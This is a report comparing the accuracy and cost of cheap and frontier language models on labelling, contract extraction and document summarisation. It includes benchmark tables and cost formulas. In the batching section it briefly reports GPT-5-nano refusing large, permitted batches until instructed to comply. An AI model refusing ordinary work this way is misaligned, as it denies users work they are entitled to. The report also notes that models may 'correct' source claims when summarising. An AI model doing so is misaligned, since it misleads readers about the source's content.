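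If every field has a fixed list of options, extraction becomes a few classifications, and the firm could use a decision model such as Jev. Li and colleagues compared Jev with three hosted language models on requests with four to eight such fields. With four fields, Jev's fees per correct answer were 60% to 81% lower, and its accuracy was a few points lower. Jev was a weaker substitute when there were more fields. The three language models were themselves budget models, so the savings are relative to models that were already cheap.

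### Linking facts

Language models often find single values more easily than they connect them. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026), models averaged F1 scores of about 65 on single fields from scientific papers and did worse when they had to combine the fields into linked records.

*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) studies a simpler form of linking called relation extraction. The model receives a sentence with two items already marked, such as a person and a school, and names the relation between them, such as "educated at". Because the model doesn't have to find the items itself, the task is closer to classification than to filling in a contract record.

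The five fine-tuned models were open-weight and had between 360 million and three billion parameters, with up to 200,000 labelled examples used for each training run. Seven datasets covered general text such as news and Wikipedia, and two covered biographies and fiction. The frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received a list of permitted labels but no worked examples. The table gives average F1 scores, which exclude pairs that both the model and the dataset marked as having no relation.

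| Model | Parameters | General text | Literary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, tuned on general text | 3 billion | 84.4 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5, tuned on general text | 0.5 billion | 82.8 | not tested |
| SmolLM3, tuned on literary text | 3 billion | not tested | 83.3 |
| SmolLM2, tuned on both | 0.36 billion | 74.7 | 76.0 |
| RoBERTa-base, tuned on each dataset | 0.125 billion | 82.6 | 79.6 |
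| GPT-5.4, zero-shot | not published | 69.3 | 57.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, zero-shot | not published | 66.2 | 53.0 |

The result for RoBERTa, an ordinary encoder, suggests that the advantage comes from training on the task. As on AG News, the tuned models had learned labelling conventions that were not in the prompt. GPT-5.4 also ran without reasoning. On the literary datasets, 13% of its answers matched no permitted label, and these all counted as wrong or as missed relations.

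The gap on the fiction dataset is also inflated, because GPT-4o wrote the labels and the tuned models partly learned to reproduce its choices. On the biographies, which people labelled, the best small model scored 91.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 83.2. Almost a quarter of the biography test examples also appeared in the training data, but removing them lowered both scores by only about a point.

A fairer test would give the frontier models the annotation guidelines and several worked examples of each label, let them reason, and restrict their answers to the permitted list. It would then compare all the models on human-labelled text from a source that none of the small models had trained on. Christou and Tsoumakas ran a three-billion-parameter model without examples in its prompt, and it still scored 82.1 on general text, but it had already seen the examples in training. A firm with a large labelled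 dataset may not be able to fine-tune a frontier model on it, so the choice between a tuned small model and a prompted frontier model is realistic. But such a firm would surely put a few of its examples in the prompt.

In the study, the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 takes about 120 milliseconds per answer on a desktop processor, compared with about 180 for the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but it scored eight points lower on general text. Both times are estimates for a prompt of about 150 tokens. One of the datasets has 268 relation types, and a prompt that lists them all is longer than that.

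Small models also failed in unexpected ways. SmolLM3 scored zero in one setup because it wrote out its reasoning instead of a label. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 28 on general text when it used labels from the wrong datasets. Both problems disappeared when the researchers trained and prompted the models with two worked examples, but a firm that skipped testing could have deployed a model that didn't work.

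### Contracts

*A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared Olava Extract, a model specialised in contracts, with five general models at extracting information from 24 whole contracts in US company filings. Lawyers labelled 508 values across 26 fields, with at least two lawyers reviewing each contract. The general models received instructions but no worked examples.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per contract | Seconds per contract |
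|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract, one contract at a time | 81.2 | 87.4 | 84.2 | $0.147 | 131 |
| Olava Extract, 24 contracts at once | same | same | same | $0.018 | 314 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.3 | 86.0 | 82.0 | $0.187 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7 | 86.2 | 81.7 | $0.258 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5 | 85.5 | 79.6 | $0.456 | 351 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.3 | 89.8 | 78.3 | $0.149 | 100 |
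| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 90.2 | 77.9 | $0.262 | 194 |

All four authors work at Onit, the company whose AI lab trained Olava Extract. The model led Gemini 3.1 Pro by about two points on 24 contracts, and the paper includes no significance test. On some fields, the gap amounts to a single contract. This suggests that the specialised model roughly matched the best general ones, but the test is too small to show that it was better. GPT-5.4 found more of the lawyers' values than Olava Extract, but it also filled in more values that the lawyers hadn't marked.

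A date or amount could count as correct even if the model's final value was wrong, provided the passage it quoted overlapped the one the lawyers had marked. Even with this lenient scoring, every model did badly on annual contract value. The best score was 47.6, and Olava Extract scored 33.3, compared with 99.0 on the names of the parties and 97.7 on governing law. The test also used only contracts in which a first pass had found at least 22 of the 26 fields, so it probably has fewer empty fields than ordinary contracts do.

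The cheapest and fastest results for Olava Extract come from different runs. Processing all 24 contracts together cut the cost to 1.8 cents each but raised the wait to more than five minutes. The reported costs for both runs also appear too low, because they match the stated hourly price for one graphics processor, but Lincoln and colleagues used two. Counting both processors would double the costs to about 3.6 cents per contract in a batch and 29 cents one at a time. Batch processing would still cost about a quarter as much as the cheapest general model, provided the firm has enough contracts to keep the hardware busy. Processing contracts one at a time would cost more than using any general model except Sonnet 4.6.

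Cheap closed models have since changed this comparison too. Claude Haiku 5.5 would read a 50,000-token contract and write 5,000 tokens for less than a cent at list price, but its accuracy on these contracts is unknown.

Olava Extract may not be small by the definition used here. The paper gives no parameter count and calls the model small because it uses only part of its parameters for each token. A frontier model wrote Olava Extract's 89,517 training labels, and other models filtered them. The result supports using an expensive model once to train a cheaper specialist, as Valdes Gonzalez suggested for classification.

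### Long documents and scattered facts

Small models fail most clearly on *ExtractBench* by Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), a different test from the one of the same name by Ferguson and colleagues. It uses 370 business documents totalling 4,869 pages. Some systems had to produce the whole answer in a single call. Others ran as agents that could open pages one by one, write and run code, and correct their answers. The table shows F1 scores.

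| System | Method | Up to 10 pages | Over 50 pages | Tables that cross pages | Tables over 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, 9 billion parameters | Single call | 87.2 | 25.3 | 64.5 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | Single call | 93.1 | 26.8 | 73.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Single call | 87.9 | 27.9 | 73.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Agent | 95.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 | 78.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Agent | 90.1 | 88.1 | 92.5 | 87.8 |

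On long documents, the single-call models mostly left records out rather than misreading them, because they would start copying a long table and stop early. Lift did only slightly worse here than Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the much larger Qwen3.6 also stopped early, so size is probably not the main cause. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a frontier model in a single call or a small model as an agent, so their results don't show how much of the difference between the agents and the single-call models comes from the model and how much from the method. Feeding a small model ten pages at a time might recover many of the missing rows. The agents cost 16 to 28 cents a page, while the commercial single-call models cost a cent or less.

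Model size doesn't reliably predict performance on poor scans either. On scanned pages, Lift scored 76.0 and Opus 4.8 scored 74.2. When Barzelay and colleagues cut the resolution of their forms to a quarter, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL fell from 96.6% to 56.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less than two points. But GPT-4o lost 29 points, and the two-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 lost only five. A firm with old scanned contracts therefore has to test models on its own scans.

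A newer test, *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence on price. It ran ten general models as agents on 100 artificial documents. Claude Opus 5.5 extracted 61 documents without error at about 41 cents a page, Sonnet 5.5 extracted 34 at about 20 cents, and Haiku 5.5 extracted 12 at about 5 cents. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 59 right at 95 cents a page, and GPT-6 Luna got none right at one cent. Price was a less reliable guide in the middle of the range. Meta's Muse Ember extracted 37 documents without error at about 6 cents a page, three more than Sonnet 5.5 at less than a third of the price.

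These success rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary paperwork, because the researchers made the documents harder until most of their trial systems failed. The teams behind this test and the earlier one both work at LlamaIndex, which sells a competing extraction service. Still, real documents contain the same kinds of difficulty. In one example, a table on page 5 lists a fund's holdings, but a note on page 2 gives a rule under which an amendment on page 32 replaces the whole table. A model that misses the rule and uses the first table can get 308 of the document's 3,986 fields wrong, even though each of those wrong values appears in the document. A firm that files later amendments alongside its supplier contracts has the same problem, even if each contract is only a few pages long.

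## Can cheaper models summarise documents accurately?

Cheap models, unless they are tiny, summarise short news articles about as accurately as expensive ones. On long documents, every model leaves out a lot, and small models leave out the most. Both findings are less certain than the results for labels and contract fields, because there is no single right answer to check a summary against.

### Faithfulness, coverage and readability

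Suppose a lawyer writes this summary of the supplier contract from the last section: "Harrow Freight and Delmar Foods have a two-year contract from April 2026, which Delmar can end on ninety days' notice." The table shows three summaries a model might write, with a score for how closely each matches the lawyer's wording.

| Model's summary | Faithful | Covers the main terms | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
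| "Harrow Freight and Delmar Foods have a two-year contract from April 2026, which either side can end on ninety days' notice." | No | Yes, but gets one wrong | 93 |
| "Harrow Freight and Delmar Foods signed a contract in March 2026." | Yes | No | 52 |
| "Delmar is tied to Harrow for two years from 1 April 2026 but may leave with ninety days' warning." | Yes | Yes | 31 |

Faithfulness means stating only what the source supports. Coverage means including what the reader needs, which varies by reader; an accountant may want only the dates. All three summaries are readable, but readability is the least useful quality for choosing a model, even though people notice it first. A reader would have to check the contract to discover that "either side" is false or that the second summary omits Delmar's right to leave.

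### How researchers score summaries

The overlap scores in the table follow a common measure called ROUGE-L. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, ignoring any words in between:

score = 100 × 2L / (m + n)

Here L is the length of that sequence, and m and n are the lengths of the two summaries. A summary scores higher the more closely its wording matches the reference, whether or not it is accurate. The "either side" summary has 21 words and shares 19 of them, in order, with the lawyer's 20-word summary, so it scores 93 despite the error. The accurate paraphrase shares only six words in order and scores 31.

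Overlap scoring works even less well when the reference summary is poor. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) compared automatic scores with human ratings on two standard sets of news articles. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, ROUGE-L ranked systems in much the same order as people who rated relevance. On XSum, a set of BBC articles, systems with higher overlap tended to be slightly less faithful. XSum uses each article's opening lines as the reference summary, and annotators judged only 37% of those references faithful. When the researchers used summaries by freelance writers as the references instead, systems with higher overlap tended to be more faithful.

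Another method splits a summary into claims and checks each against the source. This would catch the "either side" error but not the summary that leaves out most of the contract. Even a program that only copied the first sentence of every document would get a perfect score. To measure coverage, researchers can list the facts in an expert's summary and check whether the model's summary includes each one, though the result then depends on which facts the expert chose.

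Automatic checkers also make many mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested them on four collections of summaries that people had checked. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries a checker passes and the share of unfaithful ones it catches. Guessing scores 50%. The best checker averaged 77%, and none exceeded 69% on FaithBench, a set of articles chosen because checkers had disagreed about them.

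Human ratings are the usual standard for judging summaries, but raters disagree. When Zhang and colleagues asked annotators to choose between a model's summaries and the freelancers', the overall vote was a tie. Agreement between annotators was 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.32 when they judged only which summary contained more facts. Longer summaries can also look better, so the researchers kept both sets to about 50 words.

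Many recent studies use another language model to do the rating. Tamber and colleagues improved this method by showing the judge other summaries of the same article in which people had already marked the errors. With OpenAI's o3-mini as judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84%, but the judge still passed 74 of 396 summaries that contained clear errors. Strictness also varies widely between judges. Out of the same 511 answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash, three judges flagged 31, 52 and 71. The lowest count came from Gemini 2.0 Flash judging its own answers, but it was also lenient with the other models. Error rates from different judges are therefore not comparable. In medicine, *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* found that model judges often confused the criteria. Their scores followed expert opinion less closely than did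 BERTScore, an automatic measure that compares word meanings instead of exact words.

### From unsupported sentences to unfaithful summaries

Published error rates usually count the summaries that contain at least one unsupported statement. As with contract fields, if each sentence is unsupported with probability p and errors are independent, the share of n-sentence summaries with at least one is:

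share with an error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of a model's sentences are unsupported, 9.6% of its ten-sentence summaries contain at least one unsupported sentence. At a 3% rate, 26.3% do. If the summaries were only five sentences long, the same 3% rate would put errors in 14.1% of them, so a model that writes shorter summaries can look more faithful without having a lower error rate per sentence.

But errors cluster in summaries too, partly because a model that misreads a document may build several sentences on the mistake. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that in unfaithful summaries of chat conversations, an average of 43% of the tokens were unsupported for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, compared with 23% for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. If 3% of sentences were unsupported and they always came in threes, 10% of ten-sentence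 summaries would be affected, rather than the 26.3% expected if errors were independent.

Errors also cluster around particular kinds of fact. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* found hallucination rates of 23–25% across four models on reports of operations to remove clots from brain arteries. About 45% of the hallucinations gave the wrong side of the body for the vessel, and another 31% misstated which vessel the surgeons had reopened. Reviewers can therefore check those two details first.

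### Short news articles

In 2022 and early 2023, Zhang and colleagues had people rate news summaries from ten models. They used 100 articles from each news dataset, and three people rated each summary. The table shows results on CNN and Daily Mail articles for models that received no examples. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to do what a prompt asks. The parameter counts for the tuned models are the researchers' best inference.

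| Model | Parameters | Instruction-tuned | Faithful | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | No | 29% | 1.77 | 1.93 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | No | 76% | 2.65 | 3.50 |
| InstructGPT | 0.35 billion | Yes | 88% | 4.02 | 4.26 |
| InstructGPT | 6.7 billion | Yes | 97% | 4.24 | 4.59 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | Yes | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 |

The smallest instruction-tuned model beat an untuned model 500 times its size, which often failed to follow the instruction and wrote something irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning mattered more than size. Almost every model a firm would now use to summarise documents is instruction-tuned, so the comparison among the tuned models is more useful today. Increasing their size from 0.35 to 6.7 billion parameters raised faithfulness by nine points, while a further 26-fold increase added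 only two.

*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) found a similar pattern in a comparison of 19 small models. The best, including Phi3-Mini and the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, matched 70-billion-parameter models while writing shorter summaries. Instruction tuning had no consistent benefit, and untuned models were often more faithful. This conflicts with the 2023 result, perhaps because the ordinary training text of newer models contains many more instructions.

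Summary quality drops sharply below about three billion parameters. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* found that 64% of Llama 3.2 1B's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles were unfaithful, compared with 17% for Llama 3.1 8B. On XSum the figures were 70% and 25%. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) found that the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters produced more invented content than the larger ones and were worse at keeping to a length limit.

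Tamber and colleagues compared small models with leading closed models from early 2025, using o3-mini to judge the outputs. The table combines their two sets of article summaries and adds the task of writing a description of a business from structured data.

| Model | Parameters | Article summaries with errors (of 222) | Business descriptions with errors (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | not published | 31 (14%) | 20 (13%) |
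| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not published | 32 (14%) | 6 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | not published | 44 (20%) | 30 (20%) |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 44 (20%) | 37 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not published | 50 (23%) | 19 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 51 (23%) | 77 (51%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 57 (26%) | 35 (23%) |

The published ranking, which also includes question answering, puts Llama 3.1 8B last of 12 models, with an overall error rate of 28%. Most of the model's errors came from the business descriptions. On article summaries, it did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Phi-4 tied with GPT-4o. A firm that relied on the overall ranking might reject a small model because of errors on a task the firm never planned to use it for.

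These error rates are higher than a firm should expect on ordinary news because both sets of articles were selected for difficulty. One contains articles that had confused automatic checkers, and Tamber and colleagues kept articles in the other only if at least one earlier model had made an error on them. With 222 summaries, differences of a few points may also be due to chance.

### Vectara's leaderboard and reasoning models

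Vectara publishes the best-known ranking of models by how often they make unsupported statements, and scores the models with its own detector, HHEM. It also sells tools for detecting and correcting such statements, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the problem is common.

In the original version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, most articles were very short, with a median of 217 words, and the leading models had almost the same hallucination rates. In August 2025, the rate was 1.3% for GLM-4-9B-Chat, an open-weight model with nine billion parameters, and 1.2% for GPT-4.5 Preview, one of OpenAI's most expensive models at the time.

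In November 2025, Vectara introduced a harder test of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half were complex texts such as technical manuals. Vectara told each model to summarise an article using only the information in it, in no more than a fifth of the article's length. Error rates rose, especially on the longer and more complex articles, and several expensive models did badly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a budget model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%, while the new Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%.

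Reasoning models did worse than some cheaper models on this test. Price doesn't explain the pattern, because OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model that is cheap to run, also exceeded 10%. But the announcement doesn't compare the same model with reasoning on and off, so it can't show that reasoning causes the errors. A model might draw inferences that go beyond the text, or correct apparent mistakes in the document. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) attributes such corrections to alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves towards users. It also tests a prompt that tells models not to judge whether the document's claims are true.

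The detector, HHEM, may also account for part of the gap. The difference between 3.3% and 13.6% is too large to be chance across 7,700 articles, but it could arise if HHEM wrongly flags one model's style of writing more often than another's. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, compared the original leaderboard's ranking of ten models with human judgements on FaithBench. The leaderboard put 16 of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order, while the researchers' own automated judge got six wrong. However, the comparison used unusually difficult articles and an open version of HHEM, whereas the new leaderboard uses the commercial version.

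Results from that alternative judge don't show the same penalty for reasoning. In the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error rate of 6.7% and a version of DeepSeek-R1 had 9.8%, both well below the 15.9% for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. These rates combine summaries with other tasks, and the judge is itself a reasoning model. Both rankings still show that a cheaper model can match an expensive one. On the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error rate of 6.3%, slightly lower than Pro's.

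All these results predate Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and the frontier models in the price table at the start of this report, so a firm choosing among those models would need to run its own test.

### Conversations and meetings

Conversation is harder to summarise than news because the facts are spread across speakers. For example, someone proposes Friday, a colleague objects, and ten minutes later they agree on Monday. A summary that says they agreed on Friday is wrong, even though Friday appears in the transcript.

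There is much less evidence on summarising meetings than on summarising news, and the closest comparison uses short written chats. On SAMSum, a standard set of such chats, 83% of Llama 3.2 1B's summaries and 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's were unfaithful, according to *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*. Both models did worse than on news. An eight-billion-parameter model may therefore be good enough for a news digest but not for minutes that people will act on. The comparison doesn't show how much a more expensive frontier model would help, because it didn't include one.

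Small models are more promising for checking meeting summaries. Tamber and colleagues found that Bespoke-MiniCheck, a seven-billion-parameter model trained to check claims, had a balanced accuracy of 79% on summaries of council meetings. GPT-4o scored between 75% and 82%, depending on the prompt and on whether it checked whole summaries or single claims. A system could use such a checker to decide which summaries to send to a stronger model.

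### Long legal cases

*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested how well 12 models summarise 100 US civil rights cases, each of which can contain dozens of court documents. The cases were split evenly across five lengths, from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. Legal experts had already summarised the same cases, taking one to four hours on each. The researchers extracted 26 kinds of information, such as the filing date, the parties and any settlement, from the models' and the experts' summaries and compared the results. The table shows F1 scores for a selection of the models.

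| Model | Parameters | Longest input, in tokens | Cases of 32,000 tokens | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not published | 1 million | 62.7 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | not published | 1 million | 56.8 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not published | 200,000 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not published | 200,000 | 60.1 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5 | not published | 400,000 | 52.6 | 54.7 |
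| GPT-oss | 20 billion | 128,000 | 58.2 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 131,000 | 56.1 | 50.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 128,000 | 51.8 | 46.4 |

The more expensive closed models scored little or no better than the cheaper ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash came within about two points of Pro, and Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher than the more expensive Opus 4.1. On the shortest cases, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored close to Flash and ahead of GPT-5.

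The small models fell behind as the cases grew. At 512,000 tokens, Qwen3 14B scored 42.2 and Gemma 3 12B scored 36.5, compared with 51.1 for Opus 4.1 and 55.4 for GPT-5. This is partly because the researchers cut the end off each document when a case was too long for a model, so the small models received about a quarter of the text. That can't be the whole explanation, since Opus received only about two-fifths and its score fell much less.

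Even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included only 55% of the experts' information, and 67% of the information in its summaries matched theirs. Dou and colleagues conclude that models omit more than they invent. This is probably right, but the test can't measure invention directly, because true facts that the experts left out also count against the model. Some of the omissions are explained by the models' shorter summaries. On the longest cases, the experts wrote about 1,200 words, while most of the closed models wrote 500 to 800.

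The worst omissions were of facts that lawyers would care about most, such as settlements. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always got the filing date right, but the five leading models all scored below 0.2 out of 1 on settlements, which appeared in only eight of the cases and usually near the end of the file. When the researchers had models read each case in pieces and keep a running list of facts, coverage was 28 points higher than the average for those five models' summaries. This method also introduced errors, because wrong entries stayed on the list as the model kept reading.

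Qwen3 30B-A3B, a cheaper open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, did better with search tools. It scored 43.5 when it could search and read the files selectively. GPT-4.1 scored 46.9 when it read everything at once, but it used considerably more tokens. Both models were filling in the checklist rather than writing a summary, but a firm could have a model write the summary from a completed checklist.

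Large models can add unsupported information to summaries of legal text as well. For *BriefMe* (2025), a legal expert reviewed 30 low-scoring legal-brief summaries by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Some would have been acceptable without the added information, which was wrong or absent from the brief. Because the expert reviewed only low-scoring summaries, the review doesn't show how often this happens.

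### Clinical records

Hospitals have a reason to consider small open-weight models, since they can run them without sending patient records to another company. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* tested six models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on writing discharge summaries from real patient records. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, though its lead over a model three times its size was within the margin of error. All six scored below 0.2 out of 1, which the researchers took as a sign of poor quality. But the score was based on word overlap, with a penalty for the wrong length, so some of the summaries may have been accurate paraphrases.

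*Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* describes a test of three open-weight models on German-language notes at a Swiss hospital. Doctors rated the results without knowing which model wrote them. Fine-tuning helped Mixtral 8×7B do better than the larger Mixtral 8×22B and Llama 3.1 70B, which were only prompted. However, Mixtral 8×7B still has about 47 billion parameters. The doctors' ratings also agreed poorly with one another.

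Other hospital studies compare models with doctors rather than cheap models with expensive ones, but they help show which errors to test for. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries. They found the model's summaries about as correct as the doctors' and more concise, but less complete. Both clinicians reviewing a summary trusted it in 85% of cases when the model wrote it and 96% when a doctor did.

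Ten physicians who used a summary tool built into their records system had a similar experience. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, they gave 147 sets of comments, most of them positive. The inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than invented facts, so a hospital that tested a cheap model only for unsupported statements would overlook the more common problem. But an invented detail can matter more than an omission. In one case, the tool described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when the record called it "moderate".

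## When are the savings worth the extra errors?

A firm can decide whether a cheaper model is good enough once it knows what a call actually costs and has estimated what a mistake would cost.

### The cost of a call

The basic cost is input tokens times input price, plus output tokens times output price, which comes to $0.0044 for one of the firm's messages on Claude Fable 5.2. A fuller formula adds stored input, reasoning tokens and retries:

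cost of a usable answer = (fresh input × input price + stored input × stored price + (visible output + reasoning) × output price) / (1 − share of calls that fail)

If the software can't read one answer in ten and has to ask again, the cost per message rises by 11%.

If Fable produced 200 reasoning tokens before each label, the firm's monthly bill for it would rise from $4,400 to $12,400. *Switchcraft* (2026), which tests software for choosing between models, found that GPT-5-nano's average answer used 272 output tokens, of which 206 were hidden reasoning. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), reasoning made up 28% to 81% of the bill, depending on the model.

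However, discounts on stored input make it cheaper to resend the same material. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured coding agents that do this at every step. At the lowest reasoning setting, stored input made up 90% of their tokens but only 27% of their cost. Output made up under 4% of the tokens but more than half of the cost.

A firm can also put several messages in each call instead of sending the same instruction a million times. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) attributes the waste in its title to classifying one text per call. If 20 messages shared one 350-token instruction, Fable's monthly bill would fall from $4,400 to about $1,740, and the discount for work that can wait would halve that to $870. Accuracy may suffer when a call contains too many texts, so the firm would have to test for the right number. Mathur and colleagues got their best results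 from GPT-3.5 with 20 survey answers per call, and GPT-5-nano sometimes refused very large groups until the researchers added an instruction telling it to comply. With Haiku, the firm has only $55 to save by the same methods.

### Cost per finished task

A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower bill. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks, including competition maths, science questions and coding, and compared the bills for each pair of models. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (22%), the price order reversed, meaning that the model with the lower list price cost more. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 78% below GPT-5.2's, but it cost 22% more over all the tasks. On one maths problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 wrote 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini wrote 11,749. When the researchers left reasoning tokens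 out of the bills, the average number of reversals per set of tasks fell from 6.1 to 1.8. In a May 2026 revision that covers 12 sets of tasks, including some for agents, they found reversals in 32% of comparisons.

Price reversals are probably rarer in routine work, because the study used mostly hard tasks and turned reasoning fully on. But models can reason at length even when the answer is short. The most extreme reversal came from multiple-choice questions, where Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 despite its lower list price. The amount of reasoning on the same question also varied by up to 9.7 times between runs, so a firm should base its budget on a few hundred test calls.

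The extra reasoning may also add little accuracy. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compared the accuracy that reasoning added with the number of extra tokens it used. Relative to those tokens, the gain was largest on competition maths. It was also large on coding, where each step depends on the one before, but much smaller on questions that mainly test knowledge. Copying a date from a contract seems closer to a knowledge question, so a firm should try the lowest reasoning setting first.

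Some researchers calculate the cost per correct answer by dividing the total bill, including charges for wrong answers, by the number of correct answers. Moon's *The Price of Thinking* (2026) did this for 30 competition maths problems. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 of them at 2.5 cents per correct answer, while Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) reports that two lower-priced models solved none of 30 command-line tasks, so they would not have been good value at any token price.

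Fable costs almost nine times as much as Terra per correct answer, but that measure leaves out the losses a wrong answer causes. Fable got two more answers right than Terra for an extra $5.78, or $2.89 each. A buyer who would lose $10 from a wrong answer would do better with Fable, although 30 problems are too few to estimate the $2.89 precisely.

### The price of an avoided error

The same calculation gives a general rule. A firm should pay for the stronger model when

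errors avoided × cost of one error > extra price

A firm can divide the extra price of the more expensive model by the number of errors that model avoids, then compare the result with what an error costs the firm.

On the IMDB film reviews, Valdes Gonzalez reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 without examples costs $1,174.95 per million reviews and is right 96.45% of the time. The fine-tuned RoBERTa encoder costs $32.98 and is right 94.84% of the time. Claude costs 36 times as much, but the extra $1,142 avoids 16,100 errors per million reviews, or about 7 cents per avoided error. A company that answers every unhappy customer might pay that, but one that only tracks average opinion of a film wouldn't.

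If the firm has more than two models to choose from, it should work out the price of each step up from one model to the next. The table shows these prices per million reviews for the IMDB results.

| Step up | Extra cost | Errors avoided | Price of an avoided error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT to RoBERTa | $21 | 21,000 | $0.001 |
| RoBERTa to GPT-4o, zero-shot | $810 | 12,700 | $0.064 |
| GPT-4o to Claude, both zero-shot | $332 | 3,400 | $0.098 |
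| Claude, zero-shot to few-shot | $945 | 300 | $3.15 |

If an error costs 8 cents, the firm should choose GPT-4o, because switching from GPT-4o to Claude costs almost 10 cents per additional error avoided. Claude looks worth buying if RoBERTa is the only alternative, but GPT-4o achieves most of the same reduction in errors for less. Adding worked examples to Claude's prompt is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $3.

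These are January 2026 prices. Haiku 5.5 would now cost about $6 more per million reviews than RoBERTa. If it were as accurate as Sonnet 4.5, each avoided error would cost a small fraction of a cent.

On AG News, the firm doesn't need the rule, because RoBERTa is both cheaper and more accurate than Claude.

The firm can sometimes rule out a frontier model before testing it, because no model can avoid more errors than the cheap one makes. Suppose Haiku 5.5 sorts 95% of the firm's messages correctly. Fable costs $4,345 more a month and could avoid at most 50,000 errors in that time, so the firm would pay at least 8.7 cents for each error avoided. If a clerk earning $20 an hour needs 30 seconds to forward a misfiled message, an error costs about 17 cents, and Fable would have to eliminate more than half of Haiku's errors to be worth the extra cost. But if a missed fraud report costs the firm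 $50, catching 87 more a month would be enough. The firm should count each kind of error separately and multiply each count by what that kind of error costs.

Putting a price on an error is the hardest part. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) define this price as the amount of money that would leave the user indifferent between receiving it and avoiding the error. For a doctor's wrong diagnosis, they start from malpractice suits. They assume that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong and that a doctor faces one suit per 100,000 diagnoses, with two-thirds of suits arising from real errors. That makes one suit from a real error for every 1,500 errors. At $500,000 a suit, an error costs $333. This estimate includes what a court might award but not the harm to patients who never sue.

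For data extraction, a useful starting point is the cost of redoing the work. In *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026), an expert needed 21.6 minutes to extract the data from a scientific paper, or $7.20 of labor at $20 an hour. GPT-4o cost $1.17 per paper. If a bad record meant extracting the paper's data again by hand, a model that cost a dollar more per paper than GPT-4o would have to get at least 14 more papers in every 100 right to be worth the extra money.

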